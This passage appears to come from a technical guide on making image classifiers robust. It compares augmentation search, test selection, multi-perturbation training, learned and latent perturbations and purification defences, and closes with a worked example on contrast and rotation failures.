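| Kinds of robustness conflict | The network trained on both PGD examples and rotations does clearly worse on each than the networks trained on one |
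| Training failed or reduced accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack barely rises, or many seeds of the surviving failures now fail too |

With 200 tests from different seeds for each combination, the margin of error for a repair rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points. Collecting 200 failures will be hardest at the smallest distances, because ordinary networks rarely fail when a photograph becomes brighter by 2/255. If only one seed in 500 produced such a failure, 200 failures would require 100,000 seeds, ten times as many as the CIFAR-10 test set contains. Square Attack can find failures at those distances without using gradients, but not failures caused only by changes in brightness or blur.

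It would take less work to start by reanalysing the replication by Yang and colleagues, who have published their datasets, models and results. Separating the differentiable tests by dataset and by distance from the seed would show whether PGD training repaired more of them on MNIST, where many should lie within the radius.

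## Choosing a defence for the failures that remain

A defence should cover the changes that occur in use, at realistic strengths. A camera bolted to a wall never tilts by 30 degrees, so its network gains nothing from training on tilted pictures and may lose accuracy on upright ones. Too strong a change can also make the label wrong, since a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9. Protecting a network against one change may weaken it against another, as PGD training weakens it against fog. Failures that nobody has listed are the hardest to prevent, and few published defences come with evidence about them because most researchers test on the same kinds of change that they trained on.

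### Putting the generator inside the training loop

Adversarial training needs a way to find high-loss versions of each image, but the search doesn't have to be PGD. Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, used a genetic search over rotations, shifts and similar changes. Their tool, Sensei, describes each altered version of an image by a short list of settings, such as "rotate by 5 degrees, shift by 2 pixels". It works as follows:

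1. Train for one epoch on unaltered images, and give each image several random lists.
2. Before the next epoch, make new lists for each image, either by changing one setting at random or by joining the start of one list to the end of another.
3. Apply every new list to the original image and run the network on the results.
4. Train on the version with the highest loss, and keep the best lists as parents for the next epoch.

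The lists carry over between epochs, so the search for each image continues throughout training, but the loss is always computed with the current weights. The search suits rotations because it does not require a gradient with respect to the angle, and gradient search tends to get stuck on rotations.

Gao's team allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees, shifts of up to 10% of the image size, slight shearing and zooming, brightness changes of up to 32 levels out of 255, and contrast factors between 0.8 and 1.2. They counted a test image as correct only if the network classified every tested version correctly. The first column shows the average results in per cent for rotation, shifting and shearing, and the second shows them for all six changes.

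| Training | Three kinds of change (15 networks) | Six kinds of change (13 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| One random version of each image | 65.8 | 43.8 |
| Worst of ten random versions | 75.3 | 59.4 |
| Sensei | 79.9 | 66.0 |

Most of the gain comes from simply including the right kinds of change in training. Searching for bad cases adds a useful further gain, with genetic search improving on ten random tries by 5 to 7 points. Clean accuracy rose on four of the five datasets, whereas PGD training usually lowers it.

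Generating the images during training also worked better than retraining on a fixed batch of failures. On CIFAR-10, Sensei reached 70.7%, compared with 43.7% for the fixed batch. The gap on the other four datasets was 10 to 12 points. However, the fixed-batch networks trained for only five extra epochs, so some of the difference may come from shorter training.

Most of the extra computation comes from running the network on many versions of each image. A variant of Sensei skips images that the network already handles well, which cut average training time by 25%. *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications* reports that genetic search beat two random methods on a company's own images of user interfaces, but it also advises, based on interviews with the developers, that augmentation must not slow training down.

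Sensei's training and testing used the same list of changes, so its results don't show what happens with changes outside that list. The rotated images also have black corners, unlike photographs from a tilted camera. A network could learn to associate black corners with rotation, so it is safer to rotate a larger picture and crop it.

### Which failures to train on

A tester with thousands of failures has to decide which to use. Coverage seems to be a poor guide. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner retrained a network that finds people in crowded photographs. Some training sets included any altered image that sharply reduced the network's performance, while others included only those that also raised coverage.

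The scores below are calculated from the relative gains the researchers report. Each is a mean average precision, a percentage that measures how well the network finds people and draws boxes around them.

| Images added to the training set | Clean | Adversarial | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 28.7 | 25.3 |
| Natural changes, any failure | 54.7 | 46.9 | 35.3 |
| Natural changes, only if coverage rose | 54.9 | 46.0 | 34.6 |
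| Adversarial changes, any failure | 55.3 | 48.0 | 34.5 |
| Adversarial changes, only if coverage rose | 54.9 | 46.9 | 34.4 |

The coverage condition made almost no difference. More surprisingly, each kind of retraining helped about as much on the other kind of image as on its own, which seems to contradict Yan and colleagues' finding that the benefits don't transfer.

The contradiction is probably smaller than it looks. The added images came from 5,000 photographs that the original network had never trained on, and scores on clean images rose by about a quarter. More photographs of crowds would help a person detector even if they were unaltered, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't report a control trained on the unaltered versions. Dividing the corrupted score by the clean score removes some of this effect. The network originally kept 58% of its clean performance on corrupted images, and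 it kept about 65% after retraining on natural changes. The improvement on adversarial images is larger, but the team generated those images in advance and apparently didn't run new attacks against the retrained networks.

Loss is another possible guide. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, built a loop that generates tests, retrains the network and stops once accuracy on a separate set of attacks is high enough. It ranks tests by how close each one is to the worst case near its seed. For a seed $x_0$, a test $x_t$ within a radius $\varepsilon$, and a gradient $g$ at the test, the measure is

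$$c = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1 - (x_t - x_0)\cdot g.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the gradient of the loss for two pixels is $(0.5, -0.2)$. A test that changes the pixels by $(0.1, -0.1)$ scores $0.07 - 0.07 = 0$, because both pixels have already moved as far as allowed in the direction that raises the loss. A test that changes only the first pixel, by $0.1$, scores $0.07 - 0.05 = 0.02$, because moving the second pixel could still raise the loss. RobOT trains on a mixture of high-scoring and low-scoring tests.

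After 20 minutes of test generation, retraining on RobOT's tests raised accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks by an average of 51 points, compared with 34 for tests from the coverage-guided tool ADAPT, although RobOT had produced fewer tests. But the comparison favoured RobOT, which follows gradients as FGSM and PGD do. RobOT's way of ranking tests may also matter less than the result suggests, because one of its selection rules did about as well as random choice in Wang and colleagues' CLOVER study.

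CLOVER instead scores a failing test by making small random changes to it and averaging the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. If three nearby images get 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, the test scores 0.57. A test that scores 0.82 is a better choice for retraining, because the network is confidently wrong across more of the surrounding area. Selecting tests this way improved robustness by 11% to 18% more than random selection. The full tool produced 67% to 129% more improvement than ADAPT and 48% to 100% more than RobOT. These percentages compare gains, so 67% more than a 10-point gain is a 16.7-point gain.

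Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, look for neurons responsible for errors. Their tool, DeepSensor, adds slight noise to an image and divides the resulting rise in loss among the neurons using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. For example, if the loss rises by 0.2 with only neuron A active, 0.4 with only B, and 1.0 with both, then A contributes 0.2 when added first and 0.6 when added second. A's share is the average of these, 0.4, and B's is 0.6. DeepSensor then searches for images that activate as many high-share neurons as possible.

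Retraining on DeepSensor's images gave networks a robustness bound about three times as large as retraining with earlier tools did. The bound comes from CLEVER, which estimates how small a pixel change could fool the network, so it does not measure robustness to rotations. Wang and colleagues also point out that it can take hours to compute for a single input.

### A further test of gradient-based retraining

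The RobOT study also gives direct evidence on whether gradient-based retraining repairs the failures that other tools find. Wang and colleagues retrained four networks on fixed batches of FGSM and PGD examples, then tested them on adversarial examples from three coverage-driven tools. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three ways of selecting the training examples.

| Dataset | FGSM radius | DeepXplore | DLFuzz | ADAPT |
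|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 80.1 | 72.2 | 76.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | 44.6 | 33.6 | 43.3 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 24.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 17.6 |

If the original networks misclassified all of these images, as the term "adversarial examples" implies, the figures are repair rates, and gradient-based retraining repaired about three quarters of the failures on handwritten digits but less than a fifth on photographs. Accuracy tends to be lower where the training radius is smaller, as expected if the perturbation set determines what gets repaired. But the datasets also get harder in roughly the same order, and the PGD examples for Fashion-MNIST seem to have had a radius of 0.3.

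The digit results are much better than Yan and colleagues' small gains on DeepHunter's images, but the two tools change images differently. DLFuzz adds faint noise, much of which may fall within a radius of 0.3, while half of DeepHunter's changes are geometric. The study also lacks a control with ordinary extra training, and nobody checked whether people still agreed with the labels. Clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points on every dataset, which makes the method a reasonable choice for digits, but it left more than 80% of the failures on CIFAR-10 unrepaired.

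### Training on several perturbation sets at once

Suppose a network must handle $K$ kinds of change, each with its own perturbation set $S_k$. Training can target the worst of them for each image,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k}\ \max_{x' \in S_k(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big],$$

or their average,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \max_{x' \in S_k(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

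If the worst rotation of an image has a loss of 1.4 and the worst brightness change has a loss of 0.2, the worst-case objective trains only on the rotation. The average objective trains on both with equal weight, although the network already handles the brightness change well. The worst-case objective suits a system that must withstand whichever change an attacker picks, while the average is more natural when each change occurs about equally often in use. Both need a separate search for every kind of change, so three searches of ten steps take about three times as long as one.

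The worst-case objective worked well for Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network, which classified most images correctly when a pixel attack and the worst rotation and shift were applied separately. The network did less well when both were applied to the same image, so an engineer who expects combinations should train on them too.

Pixel attacks and colour changes are harder to defend against together. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) explain why with a geometric argument about the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the image. A network withstands small pixel changes better if $g$ is short, and colour changes better if $g$ is at right angles to the directions in which colours shift. But $g$ also needs a large enough component along some direction $u$ that separates the classes.

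For example, an image might have two values, with colour changes affecting only the first. If the useful direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the network's gradient $g$ must satisfy $g \cdot u \geq 1$, the shortest possible gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with length 1. To ignore colour, the gradient's first entry must be zero. The shortest gradient is then $(0, 1.25)$, which makes the network 25% more sensitive to small pixel changes. The argument covers only very small changes, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how closely the useful direction lines up with colour.

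TaFD tries to avoid the conflict by sending different attacks through different parts of the network. A small classifier uses an image's spatial frequencies to predict which group of attacks it belongs to. The main network then filters the frequencies and processes the image with weights reserved for that group. The results below are percentages for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. The pixel attack has a radius of 8/255, ACE is a colour attack, and the last column averages two pixel attacks and five colour attacks.

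| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | ACE | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average objective | 73.5 | 7.3 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| RAMP (designed for several pixel distances) | 51.3 | 25.5 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| TaFD | 76.9 | 13.6 | 37.4 | 31.9 |

TaFD had the best average accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons across three datasets, two architectures and two collections of attacks. However, its accuracy under the pixel attack is only about half that of a model trained on that attack alone. Much of the gain comes from separate weights, since the average fell to 26.0% when all images shared one path. Training took about 82 minutes with six groups, compared with 49 for the single path.

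The size of TaFD's lead is uncertain because some of the rival methods gave erratic results. On CIFAR-10, one rival's accuracy under the same pixel attack was 1.7% after training on one collection of attacks and 39.9% after training on the other. TaFD was also tested on the kinds of attack it trained on, so its results aren't evidence of protection against unseen changes.

Routing also gives an attacker a new target. Xie and colleagues attacked the small classifier and the main network together. For some attacks, the small classifier was almost always wrong, but the main network was no easier to fool. They suggest that disguising an attack as another type makes it weaker. The attack may also have been less effective because it optimised for two goals at once and its gradient passed through an approximation of the routing step. Square Attack would be a useful check because it needs no gradient.

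### Changes that no formula describes

Rotation has a formula, but snow on a road sign doesn't. One answer is to learn the change from examples. A generator $G(x, z)$ takes a photograph $x$ and a code $z$, and returns the same scene with, say, more or less snow. Training then replaces pixel changes with changes to the code:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z \in Z} L\big(\theta, G(x, z), y\big)\Big].$$

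In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) calls this model-based training and examines whether a generator that has learned a change from one dataset can be reused on another. Reuse would save a lot of work, because the generator needs a collection of pictures with and without the change to learn it. The thesis also develops a compromise between the average and worst-case objectives for pixel changes.

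A learned set is limited by the quality of its generator. A snow generator might produce only light snow, leaving the network unprepared for a blizzard. Or it might cover the sign completely, so training would use a label nobody could read from the picture. People should check a sample of images generated at the strongest setting before training.

Perceptual adversarial training doesn't require a list of changes at all. It uses a network's internal features $\phi$ to measure how different two images look and searches all images within a limit:

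$$S(x) = \big\{x' : \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \leq \varepsilon\big\}.$$

A slight shift can change many pixels a lot but the features only a little, so this set can include changes that a small pixel radius excludes. Kireev and colleagues tested a faster version of the idea on common corruptions that were absent from the training images. Average accuracy clearly improved on CIFAR-10, but the gain hardly carried over to larger photographs. Accuracy on contrast and fog also fell, so even a broad set can leave out a change that matters.

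Latent adversarial training goes one step further and alters the network's internal activations directly. If $h$ is the first part of the network and $r$ is the rest, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \varepsilon} L\big(r(h(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Searching for adversarial changes to a model's internal features takes less compute than searching over inputs because only the later layers need to run. A small change to an internal feature might also correspond to a large change to the input. In language models, embedding attacks apply this approach to the output of the first layer. Training on these attacks protected models much better against PAIR once MixAT added reworded requests.

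When a method alters activations, people can't look at the result. There may be no image that produces the altered activations, and if there is one, it may show a different object. Altering the code that an image generator takes as input always produces a picture people can check, but training this way doesn't protect against pixel attacks. For rotations or contrast changes, training on the changes themselves is safer than either method.

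### Cleaning images before classification

Purification tries to remove the harmful change from an image before it reaches the classifier, which is left unchanged. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that has learned to fill in hidden patches of a picture. The model fills the gaps well in an ordinary photograph because the visible patches are a good guide to the hidden ones. Slight adversarial noise disrupts these relationships and makes the reconstruction much worse.

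The method then runs PGD in reverse. At each step it moves every pixel slightly in the direction that *lowers* the reconstruction loss:

$$x^{s} = \mathrm{Clip}\Big(x^{s-1} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1})\big)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size and the clipping keeps the total correction small. The cleaned image goes to an ordinary classifier. The best version also fine-tunes the filling-in model with the classifier's loss.

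The defence's measured accuracy depends heavily on how the attack treats the cleaning step. The table shows the best version's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the same classifier and radius (8/255) throughout. That version was 93.1% accurate on unaltered images.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack, with no knowledge of the defence | 93.3% |
| BPDA, which uses an approximate gradient for the cleaning step | 85.4% |
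| AutoAttack with full gradients | 75.8% |
| PGD with exact gradients, 200 steps, averaged over 20 random runs per step | 62.1% |

An attack that ignores the cleaning step fails, because the step removes the noise before the classifier receives the image. An adapted attack searches for noise that survives cleaning. It calculates gradients through both the cleaning step and the classifier, and averages them over several runs because the cleaning is random. The last row should therefore guide the decision, though a better attack could still lower that result.

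This also changes the comparison with adversarial training. Dou and colleagues report 75.8% for their method under AutoAttack and 63.4% for the best adversarially trained network in their table. But they note that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion-based defences. Under the stronger attack, their method's figure falls to 62.1%, which eliminates its apparent 12-point lead.

This defence has better evidence on unseen attacks than most. The best version trained only on attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. On attacks that limit the sum of the changes, it reached 65.1% on CIFAR-10, 41.2% on CIFAR-100 and 55.5% on SVHN. On attacks that limit the Euclidean distance, it reached 73.6%, 43.3% and 70.2% on the same datasets. DiffPure, an earlier purification method, reached 44.3% and 60.8% on CIFAR-10 against these two kinds of attack, respectively. The exact figures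 are uncertain because each test used only 512 images, and the paper elsewhere gives both 69.6% and 75.5% for what seems to be the same Euclidean test.

These attacks were new to the defence, but they are all small, finely tuned pixel changes, so the results don't show whether purification works against changes in contrast or rotation. Small corrections to pixels can't turn a tilted object upright. Purification also slows down every prediction. The best version took about 30 seconds for a batch of 32 small images, or roughly one second per image, which is too slow for many live systems.

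### An example: contrast and rotation

Suppose a classifier for small colour photographs has 300 valid failures. In 180 of them the contrast is 30% to 70% of its original level, and in the other 120 the picture is rotated by up to 20 degrees. The photographs come from handheld phones, and nobody has a reason to attack the system.

PGD training is a poor choice here. Kireev and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on images with altered contrast, and Kamath and colleagues found that it did not improve accuracy on rotated images. Purification and TaFD protect against attackers, but this system doesn't need that protection.

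The contrast failures may not need a robust network at all. If $m$ is an image's mean brightness and $s$ its standard deviation, the classifier can work with

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}.$$

Lowering the contrast by a factor $c$ keeps the mean and changes the standard deviation from $s$ to $cs$, so $c$ cancels out and $z$ doesn't change. For example, a row of pixels that is half 0.2 and half 0.8 becomes $-1$ and $+1$, and so does the same row at half the contrast. The calculation has to use each picture's own mean and standard deviation, because subtracting one fixed mean from every picture, as many systems do, doesn't cancel $c$.

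The network must then train again on images in this form. The division also needs a lower limit on $s$, or it will magnify the noise in nearly blank pictures. Some failures will probably remain, because reducing a picture to 30% contrast squeezes 256 brightness levels into about 77, and rounding destroys fine detail. Training should therefore include images with contrast factors down to 0.3. Sensei's published range stops at 0.8, so an engineer would have to widen it.

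For the rotations, the evidence favours training on rotated images. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, such training gained 30 points on randomly rotated and shifted images and cost 2.6 points of clean accuracy. By the formula for weighing these two effects, the change reduces total errors if more than

$$\frac{2.6}{2.6 + 30.0} \approx 8\%$$

of the photographs arrive rotated or shifted. With Kamath and colleagues' figures for rotations of up to 180 degrees, the threshold is about 14%. The tests show failures only up to 20 degrees, so a training range of 25 or 30 is enough, unless users often hold the phone sideways.

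Random versions are a sensible start because they take little compute and Engstrom's network did as well on randomly rotated images as on upright ones. If the product must recognise an object at *every* angle in the range, the search is worth the extra compute. Across the four CIFAR-10 networks that Gao and colleagues studied, an average of 39% of images passed under all six kinds of change with random versions, 53% with the worst of ten and 60% with Sensei.

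Some training pictures should have both changes, since a dim photograph can also be crooked. Training should include both changes from the start, because later training on one change can undo an earlier repair of another. The engineer keeps the 300 failing tests and their seeds out of training and measures the result with the protocol of controls and fresh tests.

To learn something about unlisted failures, the engineer can keep one plausible change out of training and use it as a test. Fog is a good candidate because per-image normalisation corrects an even loss of contrast but not fog that thickens with distance. If the new network does worse on fog than the control, and users photograph in fog, then fog belongs in the next training set and a different unseen change must replace it in the test.
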